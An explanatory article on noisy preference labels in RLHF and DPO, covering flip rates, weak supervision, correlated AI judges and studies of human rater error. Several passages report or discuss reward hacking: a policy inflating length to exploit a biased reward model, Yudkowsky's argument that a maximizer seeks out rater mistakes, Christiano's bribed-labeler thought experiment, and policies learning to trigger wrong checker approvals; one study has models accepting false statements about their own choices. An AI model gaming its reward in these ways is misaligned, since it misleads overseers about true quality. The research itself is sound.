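# When cheap noisy preference labels are good enough and when they mislead

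## Preference labels and the kinds of error in them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or program judged better. Developers use these labels in the later stages of training a language model. A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question helpfully, evasively or wrongly, and developers use comparisons between its answers to train it to favor the better ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although much of the feedback now comes from other models.

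Many preference labels are wrong because raters hurry, users click on the answer that flatters them, or a language model used as a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Training on them can still work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on comparisons from about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model with 175 billion.

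The harm from wrong labels depends on how many there are, whether the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, and how strongly training optimizes for the labels. True quality is the standard that the labels stand in for, such as correctness or a careful expert's verdict. The flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that are wrong by that standard.

### From two answers to a trained model

In the simplest setup, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes finer scales with five or eight steps, which developers have often reduced to a choice of A or B before training. Some labels don't need a rater. In mathematics, for example, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The preferred answer isn't necessarily a good one because, as Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong, in which case the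 label only shows which was less wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues saved time by asking each rater to rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence, because misreading one answer out of nine can make all eight comparisons that include it wrong.

To turn labels into scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

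$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of picking each one. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 75% with a lead of 1.1 and 90% with a lead of 2.2. The model therefore already accounts for raters sometimes picking the lower-scoring answer, most often when the scores are close.

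A reward model is a language model with an added output that produces such a score. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ on average, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the model that produces the responses, to earn high scores:

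$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy π moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A larger β keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy for the objective above has a known form. Solving that form for the reward gives

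$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is a normalizing sum over all possible responses. Nobody can compute it in practice, but it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response y. The policy's implied score for y is then $\beta \log \rho(y)$, and the result is a loss on the policy itself:

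$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The step gets more weight when the policy's implied scores contradict the label. Suppose the policy gives the better answer an implied score 2 higher than the other. A correct label on that pair gets a weight of σ(−2), about 0.12, while a flipped label gets σ(2), about 0.88, which is about seven times as much.

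### How often labels disagree

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published noise rates and put the usual range at 20 to 40% of pairs. They report 19 to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. The rates are 15% to about 41% for language-model judges, depending on the task, and 21 to 37% for reward models. Gao and colleagues call a label noisy when it differs from the ground truth, such as a domain expert's preference. But most of the entries for judges and reward models treat ordinary human labels as the truth, so those rates also include disagreements caused by human error.

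Newer measurements fall mostly in the same range, on harder tasks and with much stronger judges. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared documents and other products from their own occupation, spending over an hour per comparison on average. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs. For *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), two of its authors and a GPT-6-generation judge read a description of a student and decided which of two tutoring answers that student would prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without.

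| Source | Whose labels, against whose | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Expert against expert | 29% |
| *GDPval* | Trained automatic grader against expert | 34% |
| Puech and colleagues | Author against author | 30% |
| Puech and colleagues | Judge against each author | 26% and 27% |
| Baig and colleagues | Researcher against researcher, before discussion | 47% |
| Baig and colleagues | The same, after discussion, strong confidence only | 32% |
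| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Judge against user | 40% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Reward models against user, average | 41% |

People don't fully agree with themselves either. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 of their old pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 68% of the time.

### What a disagreement can mean

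These percentages are not error rates, for several reasons, some of which make them overstate the error and others understate it.

When two raters are compared, some of their disagreement comes from the second rater's mistakes, so raw disagreement overstates the first rater's error rate. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and the two raters err independently, each at rate e. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2e(1−e). An error rate of 20% therefore produces 32% disagreement. On the same assumptions, the 29% disagreement between experts in *GDPval* corresponds to an error rate of about 18% each, and the automatic grader's 34% disagreement with the experts corresponds to an error rate of about 25% for the grader.

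Independence is a strong assumption, though, and when it fails the bias is in the opposite direction. Two judges that both favour long answers will agree on the pairs where that preference makes them both wrong. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of pairs, while language models agreed with other language models on more than 90%. The models may agree more because they are more accurate or because they share biases. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges matched human labels less well than a single small model trained on human preferences. If the eight judges had made independent mistakes, voting should have removed many of them.

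Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets where several people had labelled each pair. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% and 44% of the sampled disputes in the two datasets. In one, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and gets either 356 words of considerations or 53 words saying that it depends. About a fifth of the disputes came from prompts that allowed two sensible readings. Factual errors and other defects in the answers, which one annotator may notice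 and another miss, contributed to only 14% and 24%.

The pattern was similar among the safety researchers, whose task had more room for plain mistakes. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and found that in 17% of disagreements one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one person did not know relevant earlier work. Different expectations about how well a technique would work accounted for 23%, and different views of what makes a proposal valuable for another 21%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws together older research on language data, which also found that a split vote can reflect ambiguity or differing values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers the possibility that some labels don't express a preference at all.

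A standard pipeline does not account for disagreement among annotators. When Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on the two datasets, the models predicted a winner about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where everyone agreed.

Which labels count as errors depends on what the labels are for, so a flip rate is meaningful only after someone has fixed the standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for a rater: extending the designers' own judgment, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising an authority to decide how the system should behave. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For that purpose, a rater who sincerely prefers the short necklace answer when the researchers prefer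 the long one has made an error. If the rater is there to represent users, the same label is a vote, and outvoting it is more a political choice than a correction.

### Random, instance-dependent and systematic error

Once there is a standard, wrong labels differ in how far one could have predicted them.

A random error is a wrong label that nobody could predict from the prompt or the responses, such as one caused by a misclick or a lapse in attention. Every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled this way.

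Instance-dependent noise is label noise whose rate varies from pair to pair, typically because close pairs are harder to judge. The evidence for it is strong. In the three-day repetition, people chose the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. In *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on redrawing scientific figures, the automatic judge matched the human choice on 87.0% of pairs with a wide margin and 46.7% of close ones. Training data contain many close pairs because developers usually draw both answers from the same model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, noted that such pairs often have no unambiguous right answer.

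A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the responses, such as length or flattery, so a model can learn which way the labels will be wrong. The judges in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* picked the answer that used personal memories far more often than the users did, and a model trained on their labels can learn the same preference.

These kinds of error can overlap. A rater who falls back on length when two answers seem equally good produces both instance-dependent noise and systematic error. The classification also depends on what information the trained model receives. Many judges favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Ideation Arena* (2026), a comparison of research ideas, swapped the order of 500 pairs and found that ten judges kept the same verdict between 70.6 and 92.5% of the time, while an eleventh did so 45.0% of the time. This bias is consistent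 in the judge. But if the developer shuffles the order and leaves it out of the training data, no feature of the prompt or the responses predicts the mistake, so it acts as noise when the policy is trained.

### What independent flips do to a preference

Random error has a simple theory. Let P be the probability that a label without added noise favours response A over response B. Now suppose that every label flips with probability ε, whatever the pair. A recorded label favours A either because the original did and no flip occurred, with probability (1−ε)P, or because the original favoured B and a flip occurred, with probability ε(1−P). Adding the two gives

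$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the consequence easier to see:

$$\tilde P - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as ε is below one half, the factor 1−2ε is positive, so a response that would win most clean comparisons still wins most noisy ones. If ε is exactly one half, the labels carry no information, and if it is higher, the same response loses most noisy comparisons.

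The price of the noise is more labels. With n labels on a comparison, the observed share of votes for A has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), and flips barely change that. They do shrink the lead that one is trying to detect, by the factor 1−2ε. To restore the same ratio of lead to standard error, n must grow by about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

which is 4 at ε = 0.25 and 25 at ε = 0.4. Take a response that wins 80% of clean comparisons. Putting its lead two standard errors clear of a tie needs about 11 clean labels, 44 labels with a quarter of them flipped, or 278 at a flip rate of 40%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found the same factor in the number of pairs that suffices to train a policy to a given standard. Their proof covers a simplified class of policies and a corrected loss, and takes the flip rate as known. On this reckoning, labels with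 a 25% flip rate are a bargain if they cost less than a quarter as much as clean ones.

Flips shrink the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores. At a flip rate of ε = 0.25, a response that wins 90% of clean comparisons wins only 70%, and its lead drops from 2.2 to 0.85. Larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time. After flips at the same rate, these figures become 70%, 70% and 74%, but two 70% win rates imply that A should beat C 84% of the time. No set of scores fits all three. Corrected losses are designed to undo this shrinkage when the flip rate is known.

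If the flip rate differs from pair to pair, the formula still holds for each pair with its own ε, and the better response keeps its majority wherever ε is below one half. Close pairs with error rates of 30 or 40% therefore need more labels but are not misleading in themselves. An average flip rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed across pairs. An overall rate of 25% could mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong on every pair, or that every label is wrong on a recognizable quarter of the pairs.

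### Two sets of labels that are 75% correct

In a hypothetical set of 1,600 answer pairs, the longer answer is better in 1,200 pairs and the shorter one in 400. Two teams of raters label all the pairs, and each team gets 75% right. One team is careless and makes random errors. The other doesn't read the answers and always picks the longer one.

| | Careless raters | Raters who always pick the longer answer |
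|---|---|---|
| Labels that fit the rule "the better answer wins" | 1,200 (75%) | 1,200 (75%) |
| Labels that fit the rule "the longer answer wins" | 1,000 (62.5%) | 1,600 (100%) |
| Flip rate where the longer answer is better | 25% | 0% |
| Flip rate where the shorter answer is better | 25% | 100% |

The 62.5% comes from the 900 longer answers that the careless raters chose correctly and the 100 that they chose wrongly.

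Training favors the rule that fits the labels best. Quality is the best fit for the careless raters' labels, by 12.5 percentage points, and a larger sample makes that margin easier to detect. Length fits the other team's labels perfectly, so more of those labels would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule. Testing on held-out labels from the same raters doesn't help, because a model that has learned to prefer the longer response will score 100%. A small set of trustworthy labels would expose the problem if someone breaks the errors down by length, but overall accuracy alone would not, since it is 75% for both teams.

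Actual raters are seldom so extreme, but a milder bias can still affect the reward model. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is. The better answer now wins a majority in both groups. Yet a Bradley–Terry model with one term for quality and one for length fits these figures exactly with a weight of 1.3 on quality and 0.9 on length. This reward model ranks the answers in each labelled pair correctly but still rewards length. A policy trained hard against it can increase its reward by writing more, which is one way to cause over-optimization, where measured reward rises while true quality falls.

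Not every systematic error affects the labels. If a rater dislikes medical questions and mentally takes a point off every answer to them, both answers in a medical pair lose the same point, so the difference between them and the resulting label stay the same. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward of every response changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy under the KL-penalized objective. Ouyang and colleagues relied on the same invariance when they shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The error cancels only if it affects both responses equally. A rater's weakness for flattery, for example, affects the label when one answer flatters the user more than the other.

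## Weak supervision and corrupted labels in classification

The good reputation of cheap labels comes from older work on classification, where a model sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Much of that work also applies to preference labels, because a preference label is a choice between two categories.

### Learning from a teacher who makes random mistakes

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies how a program can learn a yes-or-no rule when some of its training examples are mislabeled. In the paper's example, a customs official learns to recognize smugglers by searching every traveler for a while. The official sometimes misses hidden contraband, or mistakes an innocent traveler for a smuggler because someone else hid contraband in the traveler's luggage.

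With perfect labels, the official could start from a list of candidate rules and discard each one at its first mistake. With noisy labels, this would soon eliminate the correct rule as well. Angluin and Laird proved that the official can instead keep whichever rule disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of travelers, and labels flip independently at rate ε. The rule and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

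$$d(1-\varepsilon) + (1-d)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + d(1-2\varepsilon)$$

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share ε of the labels. If ε is below one half, every worse rule disagrees more often. Noise shrinks the gap between the rules' disagreement rates by the factor 1−2ε, as it does for preferences, and the number of labels sufficient to tell the rules apart grows with 1/(1−2ε)².

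Suppose the official has 1,000 candidate rules and wants to be 98% sure of choosing one that is right about at least 80% of travelers. By Angluin and Laird's bounds, 55 labels are enough if all of them are correct, about 2,300 if a quarter are flipped, and about 14,400 if 40% are. Some of the increase comes from the change of method, because the bound for counting disagreements requires 576 labels even without noise.

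The proof holds only if the mistakes are independent. Angluin and Laird contrasted their result with one by Kearns and Li, who let an adversary choose some of the examples and their labels. For a wide range of problems, no method can succeed if the adversary's share of the examples is as large as the error the learner is willing to accept. In these problems, a learner that accepts 20% error can cope with random flips in 40% of the labels, but not with an adversary who controls 20% of the examples. Human raters' mistakes fall somewhere between these two cases.

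In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues allowed the flip rate to differ between the two categories. If labelers miss 40% of spam and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate mail, a message that is spam with probability η gets a spam label with probability 0.1 + 0.5η, which exceeds one half only if η exceeds 80%. A filter that follows the majority of labels will therefore let through messages that are between 50% and 80% likely to be spam. A developer who knows both flip rates can correct this by flagging every message whose chance of a spam label exceeds 35%, the value at η = 50%. Natarajan and colleagues proved that reweighting the training loss has this effect. They also derived a corrected loss that researchers later adapted to preference pairs. On a synthetic dataset, their methods classified over 88% of examples correctly after training with 40% of the labels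 corrupted.

### Training sets written as rules

Several sources of cheap labels can be better than one if there is some way to tell which to trust. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed that experts write short programs, called labeling functions, instead of labeling examples by hand. One function, for finding statements that a chemical causes a disease, checks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns yes if the chemical comes first, no if the disease does, and no label if the word is missing. Other functions might look the pair up in a database or return a crowd worker's label.

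The system then estimates each function's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the functions, without using any true labels. It combines their votes into a probability for each example and trains an ordinary model on those probabilities. The trained model can classify examples on which every function abstains. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which describes software for the method, gives the example of a sentence about myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, appearing after a patient received magnesium. None of the 33 functions voted on it, but the trained network correctly identified a causal claim. Later attempts to train strong language models on labels from weaker ones rely on the same kind of generalization.

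Snorkel came close to hand labeling on the chemical and disease task, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 45.3 against 47.3. On finding married couples in news articles, both scored 54.2. In a user study, biomedical researchers spent a day learning Snorkel and writing functions for the couples task. Their models averaged 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of crowdsourced hand labels.

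### Estimating accuracy from agreement

We can estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree. With only two raters, we have to assume that both are equally accurate, as in the calculation for the *GDPval* experts, but a third source makes that assumption unnecessary.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a formula for this. Rescale the accuracy p of each source to a = 2p − 1, so that a perfect source has a = 1 and a coin toss has a = 0. Let the agreement score s of two sources be the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the sources err independently once the true label is fixed, their agreement score is the product of their rescaled accuracies. Three sources give three such products, and solving them for the first source yields

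$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{s_{12}\, s_{13}}{s_{23}}}$$

For example, three sources with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% have rescaled accuracies of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their agreement scores are 0.24 for sources 1 and 2, 0.12 for sources 1 and 3, and 0.08 for sources 2 and 3. The formula gives √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6, which matches source 1's rescaled accuracy. The equations would also hold if all three sources were worse than chance by the same amounts, so the user has to assume that they are better than chance.

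Weak sources make the estimate unstable. On 1,000 items, sampling error alone can easily move the score of 0.08 by 0.03 in either direction, which puts the estimated accuracy of source 1 anywhere from 76% to 88%.

Shared errors are a worse problem because more data does not remove them. If sources 2 and 3 tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement score might rise from 0.08 to 0.30, meaning they agree on 65% of items instead of 54%. This changes the accuracy estimates even though the sources' actual accuracies are the same.

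| | Actual accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when sources 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Source 2 | 70% | 70% | 89% |
| Source 3 | 60% | 60% | 69% |

A system that weights the votes by the correct accuracies follows source 1 whenever the sources differ, so 80% of its labels are correct. With the distorted estimates it follows source 2, and 70% of its labels are correct. The distorted estimates also make the system overconfident. When sources 2 and 3 agree against source 1, it assigns their label a 90% probability of being correct, but that label is correct in only 40% of such cases if source 1 errs independently of them.

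Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case in the *Snorkel* paper. Five labeling functions are copies of the same coin flip, and five others are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the others 50% accurate, because the copies always agree with one another. Snorkel tries to prevent this by looking for functions that agree more often than their accuracies can explain. This check is impossible with only three functions, because their three pairwise agreement rates are just enough to determine three accuracies. Four functions give six agreement rates for four accuracies, so a pair that agrees unusually often can stand out.

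No such check helps when all the sources have the same bias, because the method recovers whatever the sources have in common. If every rule favors longer answers, the resulting labels will favor them too, whether or not they are better.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Developers who use language models as judges often poll several of them and take a majority vote. If k votes have the same variance and every two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1+(k−1)ρ)/k times that of a single vote. The panel is then worth as many independent votes as would give the same variance:

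$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

However large the panel becomes, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to the errors of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

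Some of this correlation could come from ambiguous items, where the judges share a sensible reading that most human annotators rejected. But on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. The result also held for preferences. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a test set in which the better answer is known, the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes. Their majority vote scored 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%.

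Choosing judges from different developers did not help much. The three pairs with the most similar errors on the sentence task each combined judges from different companies, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried methods that weight judges by accuracy, including Dawid–Skene, a 1979 forerunner of data programming. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain those judges' shared errors either.

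A unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong.

### Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

The most dramatic results in favor of cheap labels come from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) started with correctly labeled images and, for each one, added a number of images with random labels. The number of correct examples stayed the same while their share of the training set fell. They then tested the networks on correctly labeled images.

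| Images | Random labels per correct label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs in many categories) | 5 | 70%, counting the top five guesses |

In the MNIST experiment, only about 11% of the labels were right, compared with 10% for pure guessing. The network could still learn because the random labels pushed it about equally toward every digit and roughly canceled out, while the small excess of correct labels pushed it consistently toward the right one. In line with this, larger training batches, which average over more labels at a time, made the networks more robust.

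Noisier labels required a much larger training set. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the training set grew from about 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23. This is close to what simple theory predicts. The correct label's lead over any wrong one shrinks from 1/11 to 1/51, and if the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that lead, it should rise by a factor of 21. Rolnick and colleagues add that clean labels always beat the same number of noisy ones.

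They also tested structured noise, in which some wrong labels are more common than others. Each correct MNIST label came with 20 noisy ones. With uniform noise, about 14% of the images of a given digit had the right label and 9.5% had each of the nine wrong ones. They then made some wrong labels more common, until the most common one was as frequent as the right one. That label was either the digit networks most easily confuse with the true one, the digit they confuse with it least, or a random digit. In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise and fell only when the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

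### The dispute over human ratings

These experiments became part of an online argument about the risks of advanced AI. In item 20 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of reasons to expect such AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict ratings perfectly will learn the errors too, and a system that perfectly maximizes those ratings will seek out the cases that raters get wrong. Yudkowsky expects the outcome to be fatal. Others asked why biased ratings should do more than slightly lower performance, if a network can learn to read digits from 20 noisy labels for every correct one.

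A thought experiment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano shows how a model that has learned to recognize apples differs from one that has learned to predict labelers. In it, a video contains an offer to pay its labeler $100 for classifying it as an apple. The offer will not change the first model's answer, but the second model may answer "apple". Ordinary training videos contain no such offers, so both models fit the labels equally well.

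The structured-noise results support the optimists only for some kinds of error. The noise depended only on the digit, not the particular image. Every 4, however it was drawn, was more likely to be labeled 4 than any other digit. Human errors often depend on the example itself. If a third of all 4s had closed tops and labelers called every one of those a 9, only about 3% of all labels would be wrong, far fewer than in any of the experiments. But every label on those images would be 9, so the network would learn to classify them as 9s, and more data labeled the same way would only reinforce the error. The drop near the tie fits this prediction, since it suggests that the network learns whichever label is most common.

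The 20-to-1 ratio of random to correct labels is also less impressive for preferences than it sounds. With ten digits, a label can be the most common one with 14% of the votes, but with two answers it needs more than half. The same mixture would give preference pairs a flip rate of 48%, which is already tolerable in theory if there is enough data.

Still, the optimists would be roughly right about the harm from the closed-top 4s, since that error would lower accuracy by about three percentage points on a test set with the usual mix of digits. But the loss is sure to stay that small only if the mix of inputs stays fixed, as it did in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments. In reinforcement learning, the mix shifts as the policy changes, so a rare kind of answer that the reward model overrates can become common.

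Even a bias that never changes the majority label can do this. The earlier raters, for example, were still mostly right when the shorter answer was better, but they were less reliable than when the longer one was. A classification test counts only the top label, whereas a policy can gain from any difference in reward.

The pessimists' argument also has a gap, because it assumes perfect learning and maximization. In practice, training stops early, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The optimists add that language models get most of their abilities from predicting text and that feedback only adjusts them. The pessimists reply that training on all this text makes human mistakes easier for the model to predict. The image experiments can't resolve this disagreement because they didn't involve searching for inputs with high scores.

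Experiments on reinforcement learning come closer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, the programs and judges that decide whether an answer earns a reward. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though they sometimes also lowered final accuracy. Wrong approvals that the policy could learn to trigger sometimes stalled training or ruined the policy, in some cases even when they were rare at the start. This supports Yudkowsky's account of how errors get amplified, but not the prediction that the result is fatal. In one of the studies, half of the training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer can easily spot that failure, but may miss one that also fools the people who check the answers.

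## How human raters go wrong

Some of paid raters' mistakes are random, so they are equally common on every kind of question and cancel out once enough people have labeled the same pair. Others cluster on certain questions or lean in one direction, but nobody has measured what share of mistakes these make up.

### Anthropic's helpful-harmless data

In 2022 Anthropic published a widely used set of preference labels. Raters had picked the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared these labels with scores from eight highly ranked reward models.

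| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% |

On 21% of the helpful pairs and 39% of the harmless ones, fewer than half of the models agreed with the label. A single rate of flipped labels across both sets can't explain that gap, though the models may be worse at judging harm.

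Three annotators then relabeled 160 of the pairs and explained their choices. Unlike the original raters, they could answer that both responses were good or both bad. They often chose "both bad" for harmlessness pairs, typically because both answers gave harmful advice. A rater who has to pick between two such answers may pick at random or go by a trivial detail.

The annotators also found plain mistakes, mainly where all eight models had rejected the label. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred the answer that suggested asking the dog over the one that suggested a bed and toys. Among the labels that all eight models rejected and the annotators overturned, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to plain mistakes and 18% to differences in taste or standards. In the other 18%, both answers were harmful, wrong or irrelevant. These categories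 don't show whether the mistakes were random. The dog label could come from a random misclick or from a taste for jokes, which would also affect the rater's other labels.

Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the dataset automatically. They flipped every label that all eight models rejected, removed pairs in which both answers were probably bad, and kept pairs that seemed to reflect differences in taste. They then trained one model on the cleaned labels and another on the originals. GPT-4o rated the first model's answers as at least as good as the second's on 77 of 100 prompts. Some of that gain may come from preferences that GPT-4o shares with the eight reward models. Flipping is also a crude fix, since 36% of the overturned labels were not clear mistakes.

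*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) later audited the same data and ran into a similar difficulty. After training on the pairs, a reward model still preferred the rejected answer in 26% of them. In 18% of the pairs, it preferred the rejected answer both before and after training. When GPT-4 Turbo could tell the answers in those pairs apart, it agreed with the human label only 34% of the time. Either many of these labels are wrong or the two models make the same mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs.

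Audits of this kind find random errors better than systematic ones, because a model that shares the raters' biases will tend to predict the same wrong labels. A model trained on those labels is especially likely to share the biases.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

One way to check a suspicious label is to ask the rater to explain it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far such explanations can be trusted by adapting a psychology experiment on "choice blindness". Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs from the helpful-harmless data. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed the answer they had supposedly picked and asked why it was better. On four of those ten pages, it was secretly the answer they had rejected.

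The workers noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none. Language models sorted the explanations by which answer they described, with manual checks.

| What the worker wrote after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 21% |
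| Gave reasons too vague to fit either answer | 35.5% |

One worker chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the worker praised this answer as specific and accurate.

The experiment undermines the use of written reasons as a quality check, since people can defend an answer they rejected. The 91% is not an error rate, because each swap came after the worker had chosen and didn't affect the recorded label. It isn't evidence that the choices were arbitrary either, because the page showed only one answer and the workers had little reason to suspect a trick. More than one-third gave reasons that fit their original choice, probably because they remembered it and barely read the page.

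The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs; guessing would give 50%. If the workers and the original raters erred independently and equally often, each group would have been wrong about 33% of the time.

People can make systematic errors without knowing the reasons for their choices. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

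Wu also tested fifteen language models as possible replacements for human judges. Each model chose an answer and explained why, then received a friendly message that named the other answer as its choice. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the human result, because the models still had both answers and their own explanation in the conversation. When Wu had the models give their choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still caught nearly every false statement.

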